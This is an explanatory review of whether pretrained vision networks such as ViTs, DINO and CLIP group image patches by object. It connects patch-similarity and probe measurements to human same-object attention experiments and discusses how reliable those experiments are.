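# Object-level structure in the internal representations of vision networks

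## What would it mean for a vision network to represent objects?

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image and produces lists of numbers describing it, usually one list for each small region. Companies and laboratories train these networks on millions of images and then reuse the lists for tasks such as sorting photographs and analysing tissue samples. People see a picture as a collection of objects, so someone who glances at two dogs on a lawn knows at once which legs go with which head. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and neuroscience disagree about whether these lists have any comparable organisation before anyone trains the network to answer questions about objects.

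A vision network has object-level structure if its internal activity is organised by which object each region belongs to, and not only by the region's colour, texture, position or category. Separating object membership from these other properties is hard. Two regions on one dog tend to be close together, share a coat colour and belong to the category "dog", so a network that doesn't represent individual dogs could still represent the two regions similarly.

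### From a photograph to tokens

A photograph shows two brown dogs on grass. The front dog sits and wears a red collar. The rear dog wears a blue collar and stands with its head visible to the left of the front dog and its hindquarters to the right.

Most of the networks in this research are vision transformers (ViTs). *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted the design from language processing. The network first cuts the image into a grid of squares, or patches. A 224 × 224 pixel photograph, cut into 16-pixel squares, gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colour channels), and a learned linear map converts them into a vector, the patch token. The network adds to each token another learned vector that depends only on the patch's place in the grid, because the tokens would otherwise contain no information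 about position. One extra token, the class token, belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole image. The image of the two dogs enters as 197 vectors. The grid doesn't follow the dogs' outlines, so some squares lie wholly on the front dog and others straddle the line where the two coats meet.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the common ViT-Base model and 24 in ViT-Large. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network processes each token separately, using the same weights for all of them. Both operations add their output to the token's current value instead of overwriting it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. "The token at layer 8" means that sum after eight layers. By then, the token on a dog's ear may still hold the ear's colour along with much information about the rest of the picture.

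Attention matters most for objects, because no other step carries information from one patch to another. A layer runs several attention operations, or heads, side by side (12 in ViT-Base). Within a head, three learned matrices turn each token $h_i$ into a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V h_i$. To update patch $i$, the head multiplies its query with the key of every patch $j$, scales the result by the number of entries $d$ in each vector (64 in ViT-Base), and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one:

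$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

The output $o_i$ is a weighted average of the values. Suppose the picture had only three other patches, and the query from the front dog's ear scored 2 against the key from the same dog's shoulder, 1 against the rear dog's shoulder and 0 against the grass. Softmax would give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two thirds of what the ear patch received would come from its own dog. Queries and keys determine which patches a patch draws information from, and values determine what information it receives. A head need not favour patches on the same object, and could instead favour patches of the same colour or the patch directly to the left.

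Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* that the token is the smallest unit in a vision transformer, so any grouping of features into objects larger than a patch has to arise through relations between tokens. This is why many of the tests compare pairs of patches.

A convolutional network, the older design, slides small learned filters across the image. Each layer combines only neighbouring locations, so information from one side of the image takes many layers to reach the other. The equivalent of a patch token is the feature vector at one location in a layer's output grid.

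The simplest comparison between two tokens $x$ and $y$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x^\top y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. With 196 patches there are 196 × 196 such values, and researchers call the whole table a Gram matrix. One row, displayed over the photograph, shows how similar every other patch is to a chosen one. For a patch on the front dog's shoulder, the map might show high similarity over that dog alone, over both dogs, or over everything brown. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the position vectors of neighbouring patches grow similar during training, so two adjacent tokens can resemble each other because of where they are in the image, regardless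 of what they show.

### The main families of pretrained networks

The same architecture can hold very different descriptions depending on its training objective, meaning what the training procedure rewarded. Six families recur.

- Supervised classifiers learn to name the category of an image from human labels. The usual dataset is ImageNet, with 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories.
- DINO, from Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, uses no labels: a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher", a running average of its own past weights, when the two receive different crops of one image.
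- DINOv2, from Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, adds a task for individual patches, in which the student has to match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student, and trains on 142 million selected images.
- DINOv3, from Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, scales the recipe to 7 billion parameters and adds Gram anchoring, a penalty that keeps the similarities between patches from degrading during long training.
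- CLIP, from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learns to match images with their captions, using 400 million pairs from the internet.
- Masked autoencoders (MAE), from He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, learn to fill in the missing pixels after the procedure hides about 75% of the patches.

None of these objectives supplies object outlines or directly rewards a network for telling one dog from another, although a caption may mention two dogs. Interest in object-level structure grew when Caron and colleagues plotted the attention of DINO's class token in the last layer and saw the shapes of objects more clearly than in supervised networks. Gram anchoring is also relevant because it acts on relations between patches. *GramLoop* (2026), a later method that builds on DINOv3, explains that the penalty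 pulls the table of patch similarities towards the table from an earlier snapshot of the network, and leaves individual features free to change as long as their relations hold. The snapshot comes from the same unlabelled training, so the network still receives no labels showing where objects are.

### Four things that "represents objects" can mean

Much of the disagreement in this field arises because "represent objects" can refer to several abilities. A network may detect a category, group patches, tell apart objects of the same kind, or bind features to the right object. The photograph of the dogs shows how a network could have each of these abilities without the next.

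Category detection has the longest history. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a convolutional network on 2.4 million images to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without object labels. The network's last convolutional stage has 256 units, each a learned filter that produces a response at every location of a 6 × 6 grid. For each unit, they collected the 60 image regions that activated it most strongly and asked online workers to name the common theme and mark the exceptions. Many units responded to objects, including 15 to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. A network of the same design trained on ImageNet, which is rich in animals, had 15 units for dogs.

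Zhou and colleagues showed that some units could roughly locate and outline the things they responded to, but these units do not separate one object from another of the same kind. In the photograph, a dog unit responds wherever dog-like image content appears, perhaps at the front dog's face, the rear dog's face and a patch of flank. Its activity is a number at each location, and these numbers do not record whether two active locations belong to the same dog. Having 15 such units does not help, because they specialize by appearance. The nine people units, for instance, differed in the scale of the person or in what the person was doing. Zhou and colleagues also measured how much of the image a unit in the ImageNet network depends on, by covering small squares one at a time. They found a region about 70 pixels wide on average, where the architecture would allow 195. A unit with so narrow a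 field can detect faces or fur very well without ever covering a whole dog. The number of units for each object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative one for telling scenes apart, and at only 0.54 with how common it was, as one would expect of features that serve a classification task. Zhou and colleagues also counted 115 units, of the 256 in the scene network, that did not detect objects.

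Grouping requires a network to represent a relation between regions, which a category unit does not do. When one dog stands in front of another, the rear dog's head and hindquarters can appear on opposite sides of the front dog. A network groups these two regions if its activity represents them as parts of one thing. It can detect a dog in both regions without representing that they belong to the same animal. A network can also group too much. If it represents all dog patches similarly and grass differently, it has separated the dogs from the grass but merged the two dogs into one.

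To avoid that merger, a network needs individuation, the ability to represent two objects of the same category as separate. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) gives the example of two zebras, where labelling every relevant patch as zebra doesn't determine which head goes with which legs. Individuation also doesn't depend on getting the category right. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) recalls an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, in which onlookers in a film take a flying figure for a bird, then a plane, then Superman, but mean the same "it" throughout. Similarly, a network could in principle represent the two dogs as separate objects while mistaking both for foxes.

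Feature binding concerns which properties go together. The photograph contains a red collar, a blue collar, a sitting dog and a standing dog, and the same four features would be present if the dogs had swapped collars. A network could keep the two dogs' patches apart in its middle layers and still pass only a list of the four features to the class token. No later computation could recover from that list which dog wears which collar. This failure is known as the superposition catastrophe. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates it with a code made of separate entries for colour and shape, which gives the same pattern for a red apple with a green pear as for a green apple with a red pear.

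*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines binding information as $I(O; Z)$, the information that a network's representation $Z$ carries about a scene's object code $O$. The object code records which combinations of features are present as objects, while the feature code $F$ records which features are present anywhere in the scene. Some binding information comes from the features alone, because a scene with no red in it cannot contain a red square. The stricter measure, $I(O; Z \mid F)$, counts only what $Z$ adds about the objects once the features are known. For the dogs, if the two pairings of collar and posture are equally likely, the features leave exactly one bit of uncertainty about the objects, so $I(O; Z \mid F)$ is one bit for a network that binds and zero for one that only lists features.

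Experimental scores can blend these abilities. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) examined a common measure, which is how accurately one can tell from the tokens of two image patches whether they belong to the same object. One part of the signal faded as the distance between the patches grew. A weaker part persisted at any distance and tracked the object's class, so two objects of the same class were more likely to be mistaken for one object than two objects of different classes. High overall accuracy on the photograph of the dogs might therefore reflect some local grouping and some category detection, with little individuation.

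### How much outside help a test supplies

The other source of confusion is the readout, meaning anything trained on top of a network to produce an answer. If a system outlines both dogs correctly after training on thousands of hand-drawn outlines, its success is partly due to that training. Tests can be ranked by how much of this training they add.

The methods that learn the least freeze the network's weights and compare its tokens by cosine similarity, which has no learned parameters. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) does this and reports that patches on the same object tend to have the highest affinity. *Objects as Addresses* fits slightly more to data. It trains no predictor and compares the queries, keys, values and tokens of a frozen network directly, but it uses object labels on one set of images to choose which layer and head to examine,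 then tests the choice on other images.

Probes occupy the middle. A probe is a small readout that researchers train on a frozen network to find out whether some piece of information can be decoded from it. Li and colleagues train theirs on pairs of patches with labels for "same object" and "different object". In its main form the probe computes

$$\sigma\left(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b\right)$$

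where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability and the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ project the two tokens into a smaller space before comparing them. The amount of help is countable. For ViT-Large, with 1,024 numbers per token, the plainest version of this comparison learns one weight per entry, or 1,024 weights, and the full version learns that many for every dimension of the smaller space. At the high end stand systems with a large readout for detection or segmentation, and beyond them networks whose own weights change during training on the task. Siméoni and colleagues report 66.1 mean average precision on COCO, a standard benchmark for detecting objects, with DINOv3 frozen under a trained detector. This is strong evidence that the frozen descriptions are useful, but it is hard to say how much of the sorting into objects the detector learned for itself.

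A positive result is stronger evidence when the method that produced it is simpler. If plain cosine similarity separates the two dogs, the distinction is a prominent feature of the description, and almost any later computation could use it. If cosine similarity fails to separate them, that proves little, because object membership might occupy a few of the 768 dimensions while differences in colour and pose fill the rest. Li and colleagues did find the same-object signal in a low-dimensional part of the token. A successful probe shows that a simple formula can extract the information, but not that the network uses it. A probe can also learn shortcuts from its labels, for example that neighbouring patches usually share an object.

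The choice of readout can even reverse a ranking. Caron and colleagues compared self-supervised methods on image classification, first by training a linear classifier on the frozen features and then by giving each image the majority label of its most similar stored images, which requires no training. With a small ViT, the earlier method MoCo v2 beat BYOL by 72.7% to 71.4% under the linear classifier but lost by 64.4% to 66.6% when labels came from similar images. MAE is a more extreme case. He and colleagues reach 87.8% on ImageNet with a large MAE model by training its weights further for the task, but Oquab and colleagues observe that MAE features need this supervised tuning, while DINOv2 features work well without it. A claim about what a network represents therefore has to state how much training the readout involved.

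### Why theorists expected networks to fail

In 2020 and 2021 two influential reviews argued that standard networks were the wrong kind of system to represent objects at all.

Greff and colleagues attribute the problem to fixed connections. Training sets a network's weights in advance, and these largely determine how information flows. But objects appear in new combinations in every image, so a system has to link features as it processes each image and keep the links for one object separate from those for another. Greff and colleagues use the example of a photograph of two leaf-tailed geckos on a branch. People see two animals, even though most have never seen the species, both animals belong to one class, their skin matches the bark, and the branch cuts the larger one into disconnected pieces. Reserving separate features for each kind of object might avoid the superposition catastrophe,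 but the network could then no longer compare objects in common terms. If it reserved one compartment per category, it would also have no room for a second gecko. Greff and colleagues knew of the findings of Zhou and colleagues but were not persuaded by them, because they held that later work had shown such units to be "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

It is less clear how far this argument applies to vision transformers. An attention head computes its weights afresh for each image from the queries and keys, which is a form of dynamic routing, and Greff and colleagues list self-attention among the mechanisms that could represent several objects separately. But each token starts as one square of a grid, and a single dog can cover dozens of squares. The architecture makes dynamic grouping possible, but whether the network groups tokens by object depends on training.

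Peters and Kriegeskorte criticise feedforward convolutional networks, in which activity passes once from input to output. They write that such models "lack any concept of an object" and represent things as stuff, meaning texture and material that can be summarised statistically. Such a network might register a lot of dog fur without registering how many dogs there are. They argue for recurrence, in which units exchange signals repeatedly until they settle on an interpretation. One reason is that objects could have too many different smooth closed outlines for a fixed set of filters to cover, whereas neighbouring units that keep passing signals along a contour could trace any of them. They also argue that an object representation should not only group parts of a still picture but also persist when the object is hidden behind something else and follow the object as it moves. They grant that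 a feedforward network can memorise inferences it needs often and generalise from them to some extent.

A vision transformer is also feedforward in this sense, because it runs a fixed number of rounds of attention and cannot continue until its answer settles. So part of the objection still applies, and experiments on single photographs cannot address the part about movement and disappearance. Li and colleagues answer the rest by distinguishing what an architecture guarantees from what training can produce in it. Knowing which patches belong together should help a network predict the content of an image, and if it does, the network may learn this in training without a mechanism designed for it. Peters and Kriegeskorte wanted psychology to supply the tests. They recommend, among others, reaction-time experiments in which people respond faster to a target on an object that has just drawn their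 attention than to one on a neighbouring object.

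## What is the same-object advantage, and how can it be measured in a network?

The same-object advantage in people is a faster or more accurate response within one object than across two, and the reaction-time experiments that Peters and Kriegeskorte recommended measure it. The effect comes from research on visual attention, the selection of some visual information for further processing. Until the early 1980s, psychologists mostly compared attention to a spotlight that lights up a region of space and everything in it. If attention depended only on location, object boundaries would make no difference once the locations were equal. Experimenters tested this in 1984 by putting two objects in the same place, and in 1994 by putting two possible targets at the same distance from where people were attending.

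### Two judgments about a box and a line

In *Selective attention and the organization of visual information*, Duncan (1984) ran four experiments in which 108 volunteers briefly saw a box with a line struck through it. The picture was less than one degree across, which is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. The box was short or tall and had a gap in its left or right side. The line was dotted or dashed and leaned left or right. Volunteers reported one feature, two features of one object (such as the box's height and the side of its gap), or one feature of each object (such as the box's height and the line's tilt).

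People made two judgments about one object as accurately as they made a single judgment. Their accuracy fell when the second judgment concerned the other object. Moore, Pai and Palmer (2022), in *Divided attention effects in visual search are caused by objects*, explain why a spotlight of attention can't account for this. The box and the line are in the same place, so a spotlight on one also covers the other. The pictures were also the same in every condition and only the question changed, so the pictures were no harder to see in one condition than in another. Duncan also ruled out the possibility that some pairs of features were more alike or harder to judge.

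He concluded that vision first divides the whole view into objects, in parallel and without attention, and that attention then deals with one object at a time. The first step is the one that matters for networks, because it would mean that the grouping exists before any task uses it.

Kramer, Weber and Watson (1997), in *Object-Based Attentional Selection*, repeated the task with 24 students and again found higher accuracy when both features belonged to one object. To test what people select when they select an object, they flashed a red dot just after the picture on a quarter of trials, and students pressed a key as soon as they saw it. When the box and the line were on opposite sides of the screen, students responded faster if the dot appeared where the object they had just judged had been. Kramer and colleagues took this as evidence for a "grouped array", a map that groups the locations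 belonging to one object. Vecera and Farah (1994), in *Does Visual Attention Select Objects or Locations?*, had argued that people can select from a description of the object that doesn't include its location. However, when people only had to detect a target on the same box and line, Vecera and Farah's results pointed to selection by location.

This dispute also applies to vision transformers, because their patch tokens form a map of locations too. A same-object advantage between tokens would be evidence that the network groups locations, but it would not show whether the network has a single description of the whole object.

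People don't always do worse when a task involves a second object. Moore and colleagues describe an experiment by Han, Dosher and Lu in which people judged two striped patches in different places. People reported the orientation of both patches as well as they reported the orientation of one. They did worse when they had to report the orientation of one patch and the phase of the other (where its stripes fall) than when both features came from a single patch. In Moore and colleagues' own search experiments, people did much worse when they had to process several whole shapes at once, whether the shapes overlapped or stood apart. Processing several at once didn't hurt performance when a simple contrast in some feature distinguished the target. They propose that such contrasts lead to a response by a separate route that doesn't depend on objects. So if a task shows no same-object advantage,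 in people or in a network, the reason may only be that the task didn't require objects.

### A cue at one end of a rectangle

Most later work uses a design from *Shifting visual attention between objects and locations* (Egly, Driver and Rafal, 1994). Two identical outline rectangles appear, either side by side or one above the other. One end of one rectangle brightens briefly, which draws attention there. A target then appears at one of the ends, and the participant presses a key when they see it. On 75% of trials the target appears at the cued end, so participants have a reason to attend to it. On the remaining trials it appears either at the far end of the same rectangle or at the nearest end of the other rectangle.

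People responded faster on the cued rectangle, even though these two places are equally far from the cue. If attention were a spotlight centred on the cued end, response times should be the same. *How Prevalent Is Object-Based Attention?* (Pilz, Roggeveen and colleagues, 2012) gives the original figures. A misleading cue slowed responses by about 40 milliseconds, and the difference between the two rectangles was 13 milliseconds. The rectangles have the same shape and colour, so category and appearance can't explain the difference either. In the terms used for networks, the display tests individuation as well as grouping.

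Francis and Thunell ran a large online version of the experiment with 264 students, who judged whether a letter was a T or an L (*Excess success in articles on object-based attention*, 2022). The rectangles appeared alone for one second, the cue lasted 200 milliseconds, and the letter followed after a delay of 200 to 1,500 milliseconds. Students took an average of 559 milliseconds to respond when the letter appeared at the cued end, 599 at the other end of the same rectangle, and 613 on the other rectangle. The same-object advantage was therefore 14 milliseconds (613 minus 599), close to the original result.

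### Why the same object might be faster

A common explanation, described in *Neural mechanisms of object prioritization in vision*, is that attention spreads automatically along the contours of the cued object, so it already covers the far end when the target appears there. The paper adds that recent studies have challenged this account.

Another explanation is search order. When the target doesn't appear at the cue, people check the rest of the same object before they try another. On this view, attention does not favor the far end of the object before the search begins. The advantage should then disappear when people know for certain where the target will be, because they don't need to search.

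A third possibility is that switching objects takes time. To move attention, a person has to disengage it from one place, shift it and engage it somewhere else. Brown and Denney (2007) study these steps separately for locations and for objects. If disengaging from an object is slow, only responses to targets on the other rectangle are delayed. Yeshurun and Rashal (2017), in *The typical advantage of object-based attention reflects reduced spatial cost*, also explain the effect by the harm a misleading cue does to performance, which is smaller when the target is still on the cued object.

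The experiments haven't settled the matter. Chen and Cave found a same-object advantage even when people knew the target's location, which is evidence against the search-order explanation. But Francis and Thunell estimate that repeating Chen and Cave's five experiments with the same sample sizes would reproduce the full pattern of results only about 9% of the time. Their estimates are similarly low for four other articles in this debate, which disagree with one another.

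All these explanations assume that the visual system has grouped the two ends of each rectangle, but they differ on how attention uses the grouping. A test of a frozen network needs only the shared assumption. The form of the grouping is again an open question, because *Grouped Locations and Object-Based Attention* (1994) pointed out that the rectangle results could come from grouped locations as easily as from a representation of the object's structure.

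### How large and reliable the human effect is

The effect is small, and much of the published evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Francis and Thunell examined 37 articles that each reported at least four experiments, mostly with rectangles. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect fails one time in five, so four such experiments all succeed only 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). An article with small samples, small effects and no failures is therefore suspicious. For 19 of the 37 articles, Francis and Thunell put the chance of repeating the reported success below 10%. Experiments in this field often use 10 to 20 people, but they estimate from their own data that a study needs about 324 to have a 90% chance of detecting the basic effect. Small samples can also exaggerate the effect. Ten consecutive students from their study gave an advantage of 37 milliseconds,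 more than twice the true average.

The same-object advantage can also depend on the direction of the rectangles. In both large studies that used letters, horizontal rectangles produced a clear advantage, while vertical ones produced either no advantage or a disadvantage. Francis and Thunell suggest that people shift attention more easily sideways than up or down. A shift within a horizontal rectangle is sideways, so it benefits from both the direction and the shared object. When the rectangles are vertical, the sideways shift is the one between objects, so the two benefits work against each other. If the effects simply add, half the sum of the horizontal and vertical results gives the object effect, and half their difference gives the direction effect.

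| Study | Horizontal rectangles | Vertical rectangles | Object effect | Direction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, 120 people | 29.2 ms | −16.3 ms | 6.5 ms | 22.8 ms |
| Francis and Thunell, 264 people | 32.6 ms | −4.1 ms | 14.3 ms | 18.4 ms |

In both studies, direction had a larger effect than the object did. Pilz and colleagues measured an object effect of 6.5 milliseconds, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

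Pilz and colleagues also analysed each person's results separately. Of their 120 people, 106 were reliably faster when the cue was correct, but only eight of the 60 who saw horizontal rectangles showed a reliable same-object advantage. The others may also have had the effect, since a difference of a few milliseconds is hard to detect in one person's responses. The task also affects how often a study finds the advantage. In a separate experiment, 60 people did both the letter task and the original target-detection task. Pilz and colleagues drew 999 random groups of 16 from them to imitate a typical study. With both orientations combined, 92% of the groups showed a significant advantage in the detection task, but only 27% did in the letter task.

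Other evidence supports an object effect of some kind. Cavanagh, Caplovitz and colleagues (2023), in *The Architecture of Object-Based Attention*, put the usual advantage at about 15 milliseconds. They cite a study by Malcolm and Shomstein that found an advantage of around 50 milliseconds with pictures of real objects, perhaps because plain rectangles are not very salient. In another experiment they describe, people tracked several moving targets. Their performance got much worse when a bar joined each target to a distractor, even though the targets and distractors moved exactly as before. *A Diffusion Model Analysis of Object-Based Selective Attention* reports two online experiments in which people responded to a central target and tried to ignore its neighbours. The neighbours interfered more when they belonged to the same object as the target.

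Evidence from brain damage is uncertain. Cavanagh and colleagues cite a study of a patient known as DF, who had damage to a brain region that processes objects. DF responded normally to spatial cues but showed no same-object advantage. Francis and Thunell estimate a 0.2% chance that repeating the study would reproduce all of its results.

People probably show a same-object advantage, but it is about a third the size of the cueing effect it accompanies, and its exact size depends on the display and the task. The designs of the human experiments are useful for testing networks, but the effect sizes they report are poor targets for networks to match.

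### From reaction times to scores

Researchers can measure the same-object advantage in a frozen network by comparing a score for each pair of patches, such as the cosine similarity of their tokens or the output of a probe. The score replaces reaction time, which a frozen network doesn't have because it runs the same fixed steps on every image. The network shows a same-object advantage if same-object pairs score higher than cross-object pairs.

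Suppose three same-object pairs score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and three cross-object pairs score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The averages are about 0.67 and 0.43, so the mean difference is about 0.23.

The other common measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen same-object pair scores higher than a randomly chosen cross-object pair. The name stands for "area under the curve", after a graph that gives the same number. With $m$ same-object scores $s_a$ and $n$ cross-object scores $c_b$, one compares every score of one kind with every score of the other and counts a tie as half a win:

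$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_a > c_b] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_a = c_b]\right)$$

Comparing each same-object score with each cross-object score in the example gives nine pairs. The same-object scores 0.8 and 0.7 exceed all three cross-object scores, while 0.5 exceeds 0.4 and 0.3 but is below 0.6. The same-object score is therefore higher in eight of nine pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

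AUC depends only on the order of the similarity scores, while the mean difference also depends on their size. If the top score rises from 0.8 to 0.95 and the order stays the same, the mean difference grows from 0.23 to 0.28 but the AUC stays at 8/9. This makes AUC safer for comparing networks, because a mean difference of 0.05 would mean much more in a network whose similarities all lie between 0.8 and 0.9 than in one whose similarities range from 0 to 1. The mean difference is useful within one network, where it shows how far apart the two kinds of pair are.

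Neither the mean difference nor the AUC means much unless we control for position. Suppose a network's scores depend only on distance, with 0.8 for every pair of nearby patches and 0.4 for every pair of distant patches. If 90% of the same-object pairs in a set of photographs are near and 90% of the cross-object pairs are distant, the average score is 0.76 for same-object pairs and 0.44 for cross-object pairs, a mean difference of 0.32. The AUC is 0.90, slightly better than in the example above.

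Displacement matching removes this shortcut. The displacement $\delta$ of a pair is the step from one patch to the other, for instance five patches to the right and two down. Researchers compare same-object and cross-object pairs only within one displacement and then average over displacements:

$$D = \sum_{\delta} w_\delta \left(\bar{s}_\delta^{\,\mathrm{same}} - \bar{s}_\delta^{\,\mathrm{cross}}\right)$$

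Here $\bar{s}_\delta$ is the average score at displacement $\delta$, and the weights $w_\delta$ add up to one. Displacements with only one kind of pair drop out. The same procedure works for AUC, as long as each comparison is between pairs at the same displacement. The network that only measures distance now gets a mean difference of 0 and an AUC of 0.5.

Displacement matching fixes both the distance and the direction between two positions, as in tests of whether transformers can separate two objects of one kind. Matching distance alone would repeat the weakness of the rectangle task, where the direction of the shift mattered more than the object. A network may also treat a step to the side differently from an equally long step down, because its position vectors are learned in training and nothing forces them to represent both directions alike.

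Matching pairs by displacement doesn't control for colour. Two patches on one brown dog still share a colour when the other dog is black, however far apart they are. The number of pairs can also give false confidence. A grid of 196 patches yields 19,110 pairs, but they all share one photograph's lighting and layout. The photograph is therefore the statistical unit, like a participant in an experiment, and a study with 20 photographs is small however many pairs it contains.

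### Showing the rectangles to a network

The displays used in the human experiments can be given to a network as input. Francis and Thunell became interested in the rectangle task because Francis suspected that a neural network model of visual processing could explain some of the results. That model simulates how the visual system groups and separates shapes, unlike a network pretrained on photographs.

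To test a pretrained transformer that divides images into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, an experimenter could draw two solid grey bars whose ends fall at the corners of a square, seven patches apart. The top-left and top-right patches of the square lie on the same bar when the bars are horizontal and on different bars when they are vertical. The experimenter measures the similarity between these two patches' representations in each drawing and takes the difference. This test is stricter than displacement matching because the patches stay in exactly the same places. If both patches contain only plain grey, their input tokens are also the same in both drawings, so any difference in a later layer has to come from the rest of the picture, through attention.

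This comparison is biased against finding a same-object advantage, a problem the human experiments don't share. With vertical bars, the top-left and top-right patches are on different objects, and both have more grey directly below them. With horizontal bars, they are on the same object, but one has grey to its right and the other has grey to its left. If a network represents each patch together with its immediate surroundings, the representations will be more alike for the cross-object pair. A positive result would therefore be strong evidence of grouping, because it would have to overcome this bias, but a negative result could come from the bias alone.

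A human study by Marrara and Moore, whose five experiments came out best in Francis and Thunell's check, suggests a remedy. When they replaced each rectangle with two separate squares, a misleading cue still slowed people down, but the same-object advantage disappeared. It returned when rows of dots formed the outline of a rectangle. A similar test for a network would delete the middle of each bar and leave the ends and their surroundings unchanged. If the network represents two patches at opposite ends of a bar more similarly when the bar is whole than when it has a gap, neither their positions nor their immediate surroundings can explain the difference. The network could still be responding to the continuous strip of grey, which is a cue to an object, without representing the object itself.

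Even a clean result would differ in kind from the human effect. In the human experiment, a cue draws attention to one place, and the experimenter then measures how quickly the person responds to a target elsewhere. Similarity is a fixed property of two patch representations and has no direction, so the cosine between an ear patch and a shoulder patch is the same whichever comes first. The person's response also shows that their visual system has used the grouping, which neither a similarity score nor a probe's success can show about a network.

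An advantage in milliseconds also can't be compared directly with a network's AUC. In Francis and Thunell's data, the average times for the two rectangles are 14 milliseconds apart, and people's times have a standard deviation of about 100 milliseconds. If the times follow a bell curve, a random person's time on the cued rectangle is shorter than another random person's time on the other rectangle about 54% of the time, an AUC of 0.54. A network with an AUC of 0.9 isn't necessarily better at grouping than people are, because most of the spread in human times comes from how quickly each person decides and presses a key.

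Experimenters can get closer to the original human experiment by adding a cue. They could brighten one end of a bar and measure how much the tokens at the other ends change. If the token at the far end of the same bar changes more than an equally distant token on the other bar, information has spread more readily within the object. Like the human effect, this effect has a direction. But a network's layers give only an order of steps, and nothing in them corresponds to a delay of 200 or 1,500 milliseconds. Transformer attention also has little in common with human attention, because its heads process every patch at once and don't have to process objects one at a time.

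Duncan's task is harder to adapt to a network than the rectangle task. Where the line crosses the box, a single patch contains parts of both objects, so comparing patches cannot separate them there. The drop in accuracy when people must also judge the second object has no counterpart in a frozen network, because researchers can train any number of probes on it without one affecting another. Similarity between patches corresponds more closely to a task in which people decide whether two dots in a photograph lie on the same object.

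## Are patches on the same object more alike, and does this match how people group?

The simplest test of a frozen network measures the cosine similarity between one patch and all the others. These similarities form one row of the Gram matrix, and displaying them over the photograph gives an affinity map. If the network groups patches by object, the map for a patch on the front dog's shoulder should be bright over that dog and dark elsewhere.

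The full Gram matrix shows how similar each patch is to every other patch. Suppose we list the front dog's patches first, then the rear dog's, then the grass. If the network distinguishes the two dogs, the matrix has a bright square block on the diagonal for each dog. If it merges them, one larger block covers both.

Researchers looking for objects inside DINO had usually examined the attention of the class token, as Caron and colleagues did. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues argue in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* that this is the wrong place to look, because the class token has to summarise the whole image. Its attention maps often highlight irrelevant regions, and the summary dilutes object information present in the relations between patches.

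To turn an affinity map into a score, researchers choose a threshold and call every patch above it active. The true positive rate is the share of the object's patches that are active, and the false positive rate is the share of all other patches that are active. Suppose the shoulder patch has similarities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 to four other patches on the front dog, and of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 to five patches elsewhere. At a threshold of 0.55, three of the four dog patches are active and none of the others are, so the rates are 75% and 0%. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 adds one wrong patch (75% and 20%), and lowering it to 0.35 adds the last dog patch (100% and 20%). Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (the AUC) is 0.95. Comparing each dog patch with each patch elsewhere gives the same AUC, because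 the dog patch has the higher similarity in 19 of the 20 pairs.

### Two dots on a photograph

In the matching human task, people judge whether two dots in a picture lie on one object or on two. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues ran a large version with 72 undergraduates for *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*. They used photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with outlined objects, choosing ones with one object at the centre and a second overlapping it. One dot was always at the centre, and the other was about 3 or 6 degrees of visual angle away, on either the same object or a different one.

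This gave four conditions: same-close, same-far, different-close and different-far. Adeli and colleagues kept only the 255 photographs with a suitable place for the second dot in all four, so that people couldn't answer from the distance between the dots. This made 1,020 trials. Each student saw a photograph in only one condition, so about 18 students contributed to each trial's average time. The dots appeared a second before the photograph and then flickered on top of it. An eye tracker stopped the trial if the student looked away from the centre dot, so nobody could trace the object with their eyes.

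The students answered correctly 90% of the time, and they were faster when both dots lay on the same object. They were fastest when the dots were also close together, but distance had little effect when the dots lay on different objects. Accuracy stayed between 89% and 92% in all four conditions, so a higher error rate does not explain the faster responses.

Adeli and colleagues also report that students took longer on trials where a boundary inside the object separated the dots, the dots lay on parts with different textures, the dots were near an edge or on a narrow part, or the picture contained several objects of the same category. The same-object advantage was similar in all eight directions, so direction mattered less than in the rectangle task, where it had a larger effect than the object did.

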